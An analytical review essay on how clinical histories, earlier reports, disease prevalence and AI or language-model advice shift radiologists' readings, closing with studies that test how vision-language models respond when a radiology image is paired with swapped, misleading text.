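In all three comparisons d′ rose and the criterion moved little, so the radiologists did not simply become readier to say "abnormal". The sizes of the gains are less certain. Only 20 of the patients in the tumour experiment had no tumour, and specificity rose because false positives in 60 readings fell from five to one. Mullins and colleagues compared different patients, and doctors may be more likely to mention stroke when the signs are obvious, so the patients whose requests mentioned it may have had larger strokes. On MRI, which shows early strokes much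 more clearly, sensitivity was about 95% whether or not the request mentioned stroke.

Clinical history can raise d′ even when radiologists read the image exactly as before, because a symptom that is more common in patients with the disease helps to separate them from healthy patients. This effect accounted for most of the apparent gain in the ultrasound readings in *New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy*. The drawing of the painful foot is better evidence of improved detection. Patients with and without fractures both have a painful spot, so the drawing shows where to look but gives little information about whether a bone is broken. Similarly, when Rickett and colleagues (1992) told seven readers exactly where an injured limb hurt, the share of correct readings rose from 72% to 80%.

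Berbaum and colleagues (1994) tested the same question by varying when radiologists received the history. Nine readers interpreted 64 chest and abdominal films of children under three conditions, in which they knew only the child's age and sex, received the history before viewing the film, and received it after viewing. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (the ROC area), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect reader, was 0.675 without the history, 0.745 when the history came first and 0.693 when it came afterwards. The gain from receiving it afterwards was not statistically significant. If the history had worked only by changing the pretest probability, it should have helped about as much at either time. So most of the benefit seems to have come from readers searching the film better. They may instead have been reluctant to revise a judgement they had already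 made, which would be anchoring on their first impression.

A hint about what to look for helps more with some abnormalities than with others. In an experiment by Berbaum and colleagues (1988), six readers interpreted 44 chest films with and without a tentative diagnosis. The diagnosis improved their detection of varied, subtle lesions but not of simple nodules, perhaps because radiologists look for nodules on every chest film. In 1986, Berbaum's group had reported that tentative diagnoses improved performance generally, but Castillo and colleagues excluded that experiment because they doubted its quality. Cooperstein and colleagues (1990) found no significant benefit when five readers interpreted 247 chest films for nodules, collapsed lungs and other conditions.

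Readers who already do well without the history also have less to gain from it. McNeil and co-workers (1983) gave four readers 89 head CT scans, first with only the patient's age and sex and several weeks later with the full neurological history. The area under the ROC curve rose from 0.944 to 0.977.

Some apparent gains in detection may be changes in what radiologists choose to mention. Castillo and colleagues describe an experiment on neck MRI in which six readers never reported abnormalities of the vertebral arteries until the request included a question about them, and then reported them in every case. The readers may have missed the abnormalities at first, or noticed them and thought them irrelevant. A count of reported findings can't distinguish these explanations.

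### Experience

Less experienced radiologists may gain more from the history. The resident in the tumour experiment, who had one year of experience, found 64% of primary tumours without clinical information and 81% with it. The two senior radiologists improved by only seven or eight percentage points. For metastases that had spread through the blood, the resident's sensitivity rose from 31% to 63%, while specificity fell from 91% to 87%. The most experienced reader's results for these metastases did not change. Schön and colleagues had only one reader at each level of experience, so these differences could reflect the individual readers rather than their experience.

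Song, Song and colleagues, in *Impact of clinical history on film interpretation*, had three pairs of residents and one pair of qualified radiologists read the films of 109 patients, first without the clinical history and then with it. The average ROC area rose from 0.75 to 0.84 with the history, and readers at different levels of training improved. But because the history always came second, as in the tumour experiment, any change in the readers' habits between sessions would look like an effect of the history. Memory of the films is probably a smaller problem. Boone, Halligan and colleagues (2011), in *Systematic review*, found no evidence that it affects results, and describe an experiment in which seven of eight radiologists remembered none of the mammograms they had read before.

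### Histories that raise or lower suspicion

The best-known evidence of harm comes from an experiment that Joann Elmore and colleagues published in 1997. According to a press release from the University of Washington, ten radiologists read the mammograms of 100 women twice, five months apart, and in each session they had the histories of a different half of the women. Elmore's team classed a history as "alerting" if it mentioned a family history of breast cancer or an abnormality the patient had noticed, such as a lump. The radiologists recommended more follow-up tests for women without cancer when the history was alerting, and were more often falsely reassured about women with cancer when it was not. Elmore said that the history made radiologists "much less accurate", although its impact was small according to the same release.

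A criterion shift would produce these errors even if it were exactly the right size. Some women with a lump don't have cancer, and some women with cancer have an unremarkable history. A radiologist who weighs the history correctly will therefore do worse on both groups than one who ignores it, but will do better on women whose history correctly suggests whether they have cancer. The press release describes only the groups with worse results, so it can't establish whether the history did harm overall. Extra tests are also a poor measure of how a radiologist read the mammogram, because a lump may need further investigation even if the mammogram looks normal.

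*Effect of Clinical History on the Interpretation of Chest Radiographs* (Babcook, Norman and Coblentz, 1993) examined both what radiologists reported seeing and what they concluded. Four radiologists read 50 chest films of children, each accompanied by the history "bronchiolitis", an infection of the small airways, or "well child". The histories were correct for the clear-cut films and for half of the equivocal ones, and wrong for the rest. When a normal film came with a history of bronchiolitis, the radiologists reported more signs of the disease and were more confident in the diagnosis. On equivocal films of children who did have bronchiolitis, the history did not significantly change the number of signs they reported.

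A faint shadow is more likely to be a real sign of bronchiolitis if the child has the symptoms, so some of this change could be justified. But the referring doctor's note helped to produce the signs listed in the report, and the doctor may take them as independent support for the diagnosis and so count the symptoms twice. Castillo and colleagues list this experiment in their text among the studies in which history significantly improved accuracy, but their table records more false positives and slightly worse overall performance.

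*Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall* describes a more recent experiment, in which 33 radiologists searched for nodules in 47 chest films, ten of which contained one. Each radiologist read the set under two of three conditions: a history of previous cancer, a history identifying the patients as visa applicants, or no history. Among the ten radiologists who had both the cancer and the visa histories, median specificity was 54% with the cancer history and 70% with the visa history. Their sensitivity hardly differed between the two, and their scores on a combined measure that gives readers credit for marking nodules in the right place were also similar.

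This looks like a criterion shift in which the radiologists raised more false alarms without clearly finding more nodules. Some shift would be reasonable, because a person who has had cancer is more likely to have a nodule than a healthy visa applicant. But the evidence for a shift is weak, because this was the only significant result among nine comparisons, and specificity was no lower with the cancer history than with no history. Yapp's review found a similar pattern in other recent experiments that took account of location. Stempniak reports in *Having a patient’s detailed clinical history improves radiologists’ diagnostic imaging interpretation* that sensitivity rose, specificity fell and overall performance did not change significantly.

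### False histories

False histories can make readings worse, though the experiments involve few cases or lack a proper comparison. Leslie and colleagues (2000) had pairs of radiologists report 50 CT scans, first with only the patient's name, age and sex, and then with the original request. The radiologists changed 19 of their 100 reports. According to Castillo and colleagues, the request contained incorrect information in five cases, and the reports became less accurate in three of them. Elmore's team showed five of their mammograms a third time with a deliberately false history. On average, four of the ten radiologists changed their diagnosis and one changed a biopsy recommendation. Some would probably have changed their minds with the true history too, but the press release mentions no repeat reading that would show how many.

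In *Effect of Clinical Information on Brain CT Scan Interpretation*, Zhianpour and Janghorbani (2003) tested false histories on a larger scale. Three radiologists each read 100 brain scans three times, at least a month apart, first with no clinical information, then with true information, then with false information. In 180 of the 300 sets of three readings, the radiologist gave the same diagnosis every time. Zhianpour and Janghorbani conclude that 29% of reports became more accurate with the true information and 24% became less accurate with the false information.

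Their tables don't support that conclusion. They count 180 reports as correct without information, but 180 is the number of sets in which the diagnosis never changed. They then add all 87 changes that followed true information, giving 267 correct reports, and subtract all 72 changes that followed false information from the original 180, giving 108. This treats every change after true information as a correction and every change after false information as a mistake. A set in which a radiologist was right in the first two rounds and wrong in the third would not be among the 180, yet the calculation subtracts it from them. The experiment shows that radiologists often changed their diagnoses, but without repeat readings under the same conditions it can't show how many changes were due to the information.

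Even a well-run experiment of this type would not by itself demonstrate anchoring, because radiologists usually have good reason to believe a referral.

### The disease rate among the surrounding cases

Radiologists can also form expectations from the other cases they read. Egglin and Feinstein (1996) had six radiologists read 24 pulmonary angiograms (X-rays of the lung arteries) in series where either 20% or 60% of the cases had blood clots. Sensitivity was 60% in the low-rate series and 75% in the high-rate series, according to Boone and colleagues. Egglin and Feinstein called this "context bias".

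By Bayes' rule, the radiologists may have reacted too little. When the disease rate rises from 20% to 60%, the odds of disease rise sixfold, from 1/4 to 3/2, so the best criterion falls by ln(6)/d′, or 1.79/d′. If d′ stayed the same, the observed rise in sensitivity implies that the radiologists lowered their criterion by only 0.42. That would be enough only for readers with a d′ of about 4.3, who could detect 98% of clots with the criterion at the midpoint. These radiologists missed between a quarter and two-fifths of the clots, so they presumably had a much lower d′. The calculation assumes that they could work out the disease rate, which they had to infer from the cases themselves.

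Gur and colleagues varied the rate of abnormalities between 2% and 28% in experiments with 14 radiologists and 1,632 chest images, and found no significant effect on accuracy. This is compatible with the angiogram result because the two ranges barely overlap and a criterion shift leaves the ROC area unchanged. However, Gur's readers were more confident that a specific abnormality was present when abnormalities were rare, and a lower criterion in the high-rate series would have the opposite effect.

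Simply telling radiologists the disease rate also seems to have little effect on accuracy. In *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall*, Reed and colleagues gave 22 radiologists a set of 30 chest films, half of which contained nodules, and told them that 9, 15 or 22 of the films were abnormal. The ROC results changed little, but the radiologists looked at each film for longer when they expected more abnormalities.

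Low disease rates matter most in screening, where nearly everyone is healthy. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* cites estimates that screening mammography misses 20% to 30% of cancers, and examines rarity as one possible cause. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes the effect of rarity as a criterion shift. Readers may be slow to adjust their criteria when the disease rate changes, for example after a radiologist moves from a referral hospital to a primary care clinic. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, experts and novices judging images of blood cells adjusted their criteria only when told whether their answers were right. Radiologists get such feedback late or not at all, so their criteria may suit their past cases better than their current ones.

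### Knowing the outcome

An expert witness in a malpractice case often knows that a tumour was found after the disputed film was taken. To imitate this situation, researchers had 12 radiologists read 40 chest films, half of which contained a nodule. For the first reading, the radiologists were told only that each patient had had a cough for more than three weeks. Two weeks later, they read the same films again after being told that every patient had been diagnosed with a lung tumour six months after the film, and which lobe it was in.

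On average, they correctly located 35% of the nodules in the first reading and 45% in the second. They found an average of 0.9 of the five faintest nodules in the first reading and 2.1 in the second, which accounted for about two-thirds of the gain. Incorrect marks inside the named lobe rose from 115 to 153, while those elsewhere fell from 219 to 68. The hint therefore seems to have made them search the named lobe better and need less evidence to report a nodule there. Neither effect is anchoring, since someone with good reason to believe a lobe contains a tumour should search it harder and be readier to report one. But a witness who has read the film with such a hint can't fairly judge what a colleague should have seen without it.

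A hint may also draw attention away from the rest of the film. The experiment could not measure this effect, because each abnormal film contained only one nodule. *Visual Illusions in Radiology* describes a well-known demonstration of it in a different setting. Researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of a small nodule, into a case that 24 radiologists were searching for lung nodules, and 20 of them missed it. A narrow clinical question could similarly lead radiologists to miss an unexpected finding.

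### Agreement between readers

Some researchers have no reliable way to establish the right answer, so they measure whether radiologists agree with each other. In *Impact of clinical history on chest radiograph interpretation*, Test, Shah and colleagues (2012) had six radiologists read 110 chest films (including 10 duplicates) of children with suspected pneumonia, first without a clinical history and then, six months later, with one. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa rose from 0.32 to 0.53 for air bronchograms, which are air-filled airways visible against cloudy lung. It changed little for alveolar infiltrate, the type of shadow that most strongly suggests bacterial pneumonia.

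Individual readings changed more than these averages suggest. Each radiologist changed their answer about alveolar infiltrate on an average of ten of the 100 original films, with a range of six to 19. With the history, three of the radiologists became more likely to report it and two became less likely. When the history mentioned a cough, difficulty breathing and crackling sounds at the base of the left lung, four of the six radiologists changed their answer to "infiltrate" and one changed from "infiltrate" to "no infiltrate". *Impact of clinical history on chest radiograph interpretation* suggests that some radiologists use a history to support a possible finding and others use it to challenge one. Some of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency over six months. Nobody knew which children had pneumonia, so the experiment cannot show whether the histories made the readings more or less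 accurate.

Bias can even increase agreement between readers. *The Effect of Clinical Knowledge on the Evaluation of Sacroiliac Joint Radiography* reports that once readers knew the patients had spondyloarthritis, an inflammatory disease of the spine, kappa rose from 0.534 to 0.774 for the right joint and from 0.609 to 0.855 for the left. The paper acknowledges that this knowledge introduces "clinical anchoring". Readers who all lean towards the same diagnosis will agree more often, whether or not the film shows signs of it.

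### A random number presented as a colleague's estimate

Branch, Santana and Hegdé (2022), in *Biasing Influence of ‘Mental Shortcuts’ on Diagnostic Decision-Making*, came closest to repeating the wheel-of-fortune experiment with radiologists. They showed each radiologist a random number and said it was a colleague's estimate of the percentage chance that the next mammogram showed cancer. The radiologist gave an initial estimate, viewed the mammogram, and gave a final estimate. Half of the mammograms showed cancer.

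In Branch and colleagues' first study, 12 radiologists each read 12 mammograms, all accompanied by a number. The ROC area for their final estimates was 0.46, no better than guessing. In the second study, 15 radiologists each read six mammograms with a number and six without. The ROC area was 0.48 with the number and 0.71 without it. The researchers conclude that the radiologists ignored the evidence in the mammogram when they had the number, but detected cancer "highly accurately" without it.

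Both conclusions are too strong. An ROC area of 0.71 means that a mammogram with cancer received a higher estimate than one without cancer only 71% of the time. Branch and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the final estimates. Without the number, cancer raised the estimate by 9.2 percentage points (standard error 5.8), which is not significantly different from zero. With the number, cancer raised it by 0.5 points (standard error 4.6). The difference between these effects could easily be due to chance. The ROC areas differ more clearly, but they pool answers from people who may have used the percentage scale differently. The conditions were also unlike clinical work. A third of the readings in the second study allowed only 0.2 seconds to view the mammogram, although viewing time had no significant effect on the results.

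The radiologists' initial estimates closely followed the number, with a correlation of 0.68. That isn't anchoring, because they hadn't seen the mammogram and had no other information about the patient. Even their final estimates should have moved somewhat towards the number, because they believed it came from a colleague.

Reasonable trust in the random number could lower a radiologist's ROC area from 0.71 to about 0.59. This estimate assumes that the radiologist treats the number as a correct pretest probability and adds its log odds to the evidence from the mammogram, and that the numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 100. An ROC area of 0.71 corresponds to a d′ of 0.78. On the log-odds scale, the mammogram then separates patients with and without cancer by d′², or 0.61, and the evidence within each group has a standard deviation of 0.78. The log odds of the random numbers have a standard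 deviation of 1.81, so the combined standard deviation is √(0.78² + 1.81²), or 1.97. This reduces d′ to 0.61/1.97, or 0.31, which corresponds to an ROC area of about 0.59.

Trust in a supposed colleague could therefore explain about half of the drop from 0.71 to 0.48. Anchoring may explain the other half, but each figure in the second study comes from only about 90 readings and has a margin of error of at least 0.1. The first study found a similar result, which makes chance less likely, though that study had no condition without the number.

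Branch and colleagues call their work a pilot study and expect the effect to be weaker under most conditions. They found no significant influence of specialty or years of experience, but each study included only six mammography specialists. They also suggest that the radiologists would have more or less ignored the numbers if they had believed novices supplied them.

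## How earlier reports and other opinions change radiologists' readings

A clinical history gives a radiologist evidence from outside the images, such as symptoms, while a prior report gives another reader's conclusion. That reader saw earlier images of the same body, often with the same abnormality, so anything that misled them may also mislead the next reader. Two reports that agree may therefore be only slightly stronger evidence than one, even if neither radiologist copied the other. Published cases illustrate how a mistake could pass from one report to the next, but they can't establish that the earlier report caused the later mistake, and few researchers have run experiments on the question. More experiments have studied a newer kind of second opinion, the suggestions of AI software.

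### How one mistake passes through several reports

The dental crown that went unreported on three chest films is a simple example. The patient also had a dialysis catheter, an electronic device over his heart, and cloudy areas in both lungs. A radiologist who noticed another dense object could have taken it for harmless equipment and left it out of the report.

A month later, a radiologist who read that report couldn't tell whether its author had overlooked the object or had seen and dismissed it. Comparing the two films might have been falsely reassuring, because an unchanged object is usually less worrying than a new one. By the third film, two reports had failed to mention the object. If the second radiologist had relied on the first report, the two reflected only one independent judgement, but a reader could easily have counted two. The clinician eventually spotted the object, and doctors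 removed it through a bronchoscope.

Haddad and colleagues argue that the radiologists probably saw the crown and misjudged it, because it is so obvious on the films. That inference is weak, because radiologists can fail to notice obvious things. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports that in an experiment with a gorilla hidden in a lung scan, eye tracking confirmed that 12 of the 20 radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked straight at it. Onder and colleagues class satisfaction of report as an error of either perception or interpretation, depending on the case.

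An earlier report can also lead a radiologist to see disease that isn't there. *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2023) describes a 60-year-old man with cancer of the oesophagus. A PET-CT scan, which shows how much radioactive tracer tissues take up, revealed a mildly active nodule in his pelvis, and the report suggested that the cancer had spread there. The radiologist who read the later MRI agreed. But the nodule had the ringed appearance typical of a nerve tumour and lay close to a large bundle of nerves. The radiologist had good reason to suspect spread, given the known cancer, but gave too little weight to what the MRI showed.

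### How common repeated errors are

The best-known figures come from *Fool me twice* (Kim and Mansfield, 2014), a review of 656 examinations with delayed diagnoses at a US Army medical centre. On average, 251 days passed between the first mistake and the correct diagnosis, according to Health Imaging's *Delayed diagnoses in radiology unrecognized due to multiple errors*. In 196 cases (30%), radiologists missed the diagnosis again on a later examination. X-rays accounted for 54% of the first misses and 60% of the repeated ones, according to AuntMinnie's *One third of delayed diagnoses not recognized on subsequent exams*.

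Kim and Mansfield could assign several causes to one case, and counted 1,269 errors in all. They classed 42% as under-reading, in which the radiologist didn't report a visible abnormality, and 22% as satisfaction of search. They attributed only 6% to satisfaction of report, in which the radiologist trusted an earlier report too much, and 5% to failure to consult earlier images.

Six per cent of the 1,269 errors is about 76. Even if each of these occurred in a different patient, satisfaction of report could explain at most about two-fifths of the 196 repeated misses. But the reviewers had to infer the cause afterwards, and a repeated omission looks the same whether or not the radiologist relied on the earlier report.

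Repeated misses would be common even if nobody read old reports. Zhang and colleagues put the error rate among abnormal examinations at about 30%. If each reading were independent, radiologists would miss about 30% of the missed abnormalities again, which is also the share that Kim and Mansfield found. The expected share is probably higher because a missed abnormality is likely to be a difficult one. Suppose half of all abnormalities are easy and radiologists miss 10% of them, while the other half are hard and they miss 50%. The overall miss rate is 30%, but five-sixths of the missed abnormalities are hard, so a second, independent reader would miss 43% of all the abnormalities the first reader missed.

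The comparison is rough because the series includes only mistakes that someone eventually discovered and that the hospital discussed at its problem case conferences. A mistake that every later radiologist repeated would not be included. The series is good evidence that errors persist, but it can't show how many the later radiologists would have avoided if they had not seen the earlier reports.

### Separating the old image from the old report

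Radiologists usually receive the earlier image and its report together. They can use the image to judge for themselves whether something has changed, while the report gives them someone else's judgement. In the case of the man whose lung tumour grew inside old scarring, Onder and colleagues recorded both a failure to compare images and too much trust in reports. Comparing the images properly might have shown the growth, which the reports obscured.

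A radiologist's reading also depends on which earlier image they use for comparison. Zhang and colleagues describe a 71-year-old man who had repeated scans after surgery for colon cancer. A radiologist compared a small lung nodule only with the most recent scan and reported no change. The nodule had been growing slowly across the whole series, and it turned out to be a metastasis. Each report of "no change" could be roughly true of the last interval and still mislead anyone who took it to cover the whole period.

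Aideyan, Berbaum and Smith (1995), in *Influence of Prior Radiologic Information on the Interpretation of Radiographic Examinations*, studied the influence of old images and old reports separately in a working hospital. Thirty-five radiologists interpreted 311 X-ray cases, first with only the information on the request. They then received the old films and the old reports one at a time, in random order, and revised their reading after each. All three readings took place in one sitting.

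| Order of information | New observations | Changed diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Old reports first | 17.3% of cases | 14% |
| then old films | 19.9% | 9% |
| Old films first | 16.9% | 11% |
| then old reports | 7.3% | 5% |

After radiologists had read the reports, seeing the old films still led to new observations in about a fifth of cases. Reading the reports after the films added much less. This suggests that the films provide most of the information in the reports, and some that the reports lack. The films also increased confidence the most.

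These figures don't show whether the changes made the readings more accurate, and confidence can rise even when a reading gets worse. Some of the new observations may have come from looking at the film again, since no group took a second look without new information. The experiment was also poorly suited to detecting alliterative error, because every radiologist had interpreted the current film before seeing the old report. The report therefore couldn't have led them to skip part of the film on the first reading.

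Fewer studies have a firm check on the diagnosis. Lange, Petersen and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of Prior Imaging Information on Diagnostic Accuracy for Focal Skeletal Processes*, cite earlier X-ray research as evidence that radiologists miss more when they read a negative report before looking at the images. But they found only four studies on the value of access to earlier examinations. All four relied on questionnaires asking radiologists whether it had helped, a method unlikely to detect cases where a radiologist repeated an earlier mistake.

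Lange and colleagues instead compared the original scan reports with the results of 216 bone lesion biopsies. The patients had each had at least two of X-ray, CT and MRI in the six months before biopsy. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between scans that followed another type of scan and scans that did not. But whenever an initial MRI report was wrong about whether a lesion was benign or malignant, every later CT report contained the same error. CT specificity was 94% without an earlier MRI and 44% after one.

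This pattern rests on very few scans. Only 29 CT scans followed an MRI, and nine of those were of benign lesions, so the 44% is four correct reports out of nine. Doctors may also order a CT scan after an MRI because the case is confusing. The radiologists could see the earlier images as well as the reports, so the study can't separate their effects.

Following the MRI may even have been correct reasoning. In this group of patients, 61% of the lesions were malignant. MRI had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 81%, while CT had 73.5% and 86%. If the MRI suggests a benign lesion, the CT alone suggests a malignant one, and the two scans err independently, the odds of cancer are 1.57 × 0.10 × 5.1, or about 0.8. That is a probability of 44%, so "benign" is still the better answer. With the results reversed, the probability is about 70%, and "malignant" is the better answer. A CT radiologist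 who reasoned perfectly would therefore repeat the MRI's mistakes, both when it missed a cancer and when it wrongly suggested one. This becomes dangerous if the treating doctor then reads the CT report as independent confirmation of the MRI.

An earlier report influences radiologists less when they know it was wrong. In the chest-film experiment, the 12 radiologists learned before rereading the films that the patients later had lung tumours and that the films had originally been reported as normal, according to Diagnostic Imaging. They still found more nodules than before. An anchoring experiment must give readers some reason to believe the report. Changing only the report while keeping the film the same, as researchers have done with AI models, would avoid this problem.

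### AI suggestions as an earlier opinion

Radiologists increasingly see an AI program's opinion before they form their own. Automation bias is the tendency to favour suggestions from automated systems. It overlaps with anchoring when a reader shifts towards the suggestion more than its reliability justifies. AI suggestions are easier to study than old reports because experimenters can choose whether they are right or wrong.

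AI suggestions can help overall. In MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening, AI-supported readers found 244 cancers and the comparison group found 203, with no increase in false positives (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026, *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*). Readers in that trial first looked at each mammogram without the AI's marks, then with them. The AI also decided which mammograms needed a second reader, so the result can't be attributed to the marks alone. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that AI support improved detection while radiologists spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. That is efficient when the AI has flagged the right areas, but it leaves less attention for a cancer the AI has missed.

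In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested how incorrect AI suggestions affect mammogram readers. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. For cancers that the AI missed, median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. But on healthy women's mammograms that the AI had wrongly flagged, specificity rose from 21% to 39%.

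This is stronger evidence than an error series because the same readers had read the same mammograms unaided. But the AI reading always came second, and a general move towards a stricter criterion could explain both changes. The readers' gaze changed only slightly. On the missed cancers, they made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it, and their fixations were about 4% shorter with AI. These changes seem too small to account for most of the drop in sensitivity, so the readers may have seen many of the cancers and decided not to report them.

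In the 60 cases analysed, the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers (35%) and correctly left 6 of 20 healthy cases (30%) unflagged. A missing flag was therefore about as common with cancer as without it, so it was almost no evidence of whether cancer was present. By that standard, the readers relied on it far too much. However, they may reasonably have expected the AI to be more accurate, because the test set probably contained many more AI errors than they would meet in screening.

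In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion and showed them suggested grades that they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. In another experiment, described in RSNA's *AI influences diagnostic decisions*, radiologists and other doctors received chest X-rays with the clinical history and an AI diagnosis. Each diagnosis was explained with either a box around the abnormality or similar images from earlier cases. The chest X-ray results below come from Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*.

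| Readers | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Mammograms, moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Mammograms, very experienced | 82% | 46% |
| Chest X-rays, AI drew a box | 93% | 24% |
| Chest X-rays, AI displayed similar cases | 85% | 26% |

The gaps are very large, but they combine the benefit of correct advice with the harm of wrong advice. Without unaided readings of the same images, it is impossible to tell how many readers the AI misled. The mammogram readers also had a good reason to trust the system, because its first ten suggestions were correct. Anyone who had copied it on the next 40 mammograms would have scored 70%, while the inexperienced readers scored about 62% and the very experienced about 71%, so it was partly sensible for the less experienced readers to rely on it more. AuntMinnie's *Model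 confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes an experiment with ten readers and 100 chest imaging cases. The researchers likewise suggest that expertise may protect against persuasive but wrong explanations.

Forming an opinion first may protect radiologists from wrong advice less than expected. Researchers in Milan gave radiologists deliberately wrong advice on breast images, as AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* reports. Radiologists followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) when it came before their own reading and in 61 of 180 (33.9%) when it came afterwards, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. The two rates may not measure the same thing, because some radiologists who agree with advice given first would have made the same mistake without it, whereas a change of mind is visible when the advice comes second.

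### Advice from language models

Large language models can explain their suggestions, which can help a doctor check the answer or make a wrong one more convincing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of training in using and critically evaluating AI. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT. Half were offered error-free advice, and the other half were offered advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors consulted the advice.

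Doctors given the error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, the difference on those cases was about 28 points. The training did not make the doctors immune to the errors, and whether it helped is unknown because the trial had no untrained group. Every group used ChatGPT, so part of the difference may reflect help from the error-free advice rather than harm from the flawed advice. The cases were written descriptions, so the doctors had no images to check the advice against. A further trial, *Mitigating automation bias in physician LLM diagnostic reasoning using behavioral nudges*, will test whether warnings about the model's reliability reduce such errors.

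In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with images each, either alone or with advice from GPT-4. The advice took one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone. The single diagnosis raised it by 5.0 points and the list by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant.

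In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, when the model's advice was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 30% of readings with step-by-step reasoning, in 25% to 31% with the single diagnosis, and in 63% to 80% with the list, depending on whether the list's explanation was correct. The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists recognise the model's mistakes. The figures support this when the reasoning is compared with the list, but not when it is compared with the single diagnosis.

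The model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave a single diagnosis (75%) or a list (65% for the first item). When the researchers kept only the cases in which the model was equally right or wrong in all three formats, radiologists scored 96% with the list and 94% with the reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after statistical adjustment for the correctness of the advice, so the format may matter. But some of its apparent benefit came from better advice, and GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, including those who had its help.

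## Testing image-reading models with misleading text and old reports

When researchers give vision-language models false text with a radiology image, many of the models' correct answers become wrong, even for models from the largest AI companies. It is harder to establish whether the models give the text too much weight, because many of them read images so poorly that they should rely more on the text than on their own reading.

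### Swapping the text or the film

The main method comes from *On the Risk of Misleading Reports* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2025). The experimenters give a model an image and a text from the same patient, whose diagnosis is either "normal" or "abnormal". They replace the text with one from a patient with the opposite diagnosis and ask the model again. Then they restore the original text and replace the image instead. A model that relies mainly on the text changes its answer when the text is replaced, but not when the image is.

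Restrepo and colleagues first applied the method to six open models, using 10,000 chest films and 2,000 eye images to check for glaucoma. The models depended heavily on the text, and after a text swap they often gave wrong answers with high confidence. For the chest films, however, the text was the radiology report, so a model that correctly interpreted a diseased patient's report would reasonably diagnose disease with high confidence.

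In 2026, Restrepo and colleagues repeated the test on eight models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They chose 1,000 films from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays with their reports. Half were normal, and each of the others had exactly one of five abnormalities, most often fluid around the lungs or partial collapse of a lung. The models answered yes or no, so guessing would score 0.50. For the "film swapped" column in the table, the researchers still scored the original patient's diagnosis as correct, so a high score there means that the model ignored the new film.

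| Model | Matching film and text | Text swapped | Film swapped | Text only | Film only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

The film did not improve the answers of Qwen2-VL and LLaVA 1.5, which scored no better than chance with the film alone and did just as well when given only the text. The text swap affected the medical model MedGemma slightly less, lowering its score from 0.76 to 0.28. MedGemma scored 0.81 with the text alone, so adding the film made its answers worse.

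The negative flip rates after the text swap ranged from 0.313 to 0.660. Most of these rates fit the 2025 paper's formula, which divides by all cases, not just those initially right. MedGemma's rate of 0.599 therefore means that about 79% of its correct answers became wrong.

It is unclear what text the models received in the 2026 test. The paper's methods section describes each film's text as a report of the findings in one sentence and as the indication or history in another, and calls the replacement text a report. A doctor writes the indication before anyone has interpreted the film, whereas a report on the film contains the answer used for scoring, since software assigned the diagnostic labels in this collection by analysing the reports. A model that follows the wrong report is therefore more like a radiologist who copies a colleague's finished reading than one who is misled by the reason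 for the scan.

Six very different models scored between 0.78 and 0.83 from the text alone, which suggests that the text revealed the diagnosis in most cases but not all. These scores seem low for full reports and high for indications, so they don't show which kind of text the models were given. Either way, the text was not a report on an earlier scan, so the swap doesn't test for alliterative error.

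### Whether following the text was a mistake

The text-only scores suggest that the models may have had good reason to follow the text. GPT-5 got 83% of cases right from the text and 67% from the film. If it was equally accurate on normal and abnormal cases, the likelihood ratio is 0.83/0.17, or 4.9, for its verdict from the text and 0.67/0.33, or 2.0, for its verdict from the film. When the two disagree, the odds are 4.9 to 2.0 in favour of the text, a probability of 71%. A reader who had only these two verdicts would do best to follow the text every time. After a text swap, that policy would give an accuracy of 17%, because the new text suggests the wrong answer in 83% of cases. GPT-5 scored 18% after the swap and Gemini 3 Pro scored 17%.

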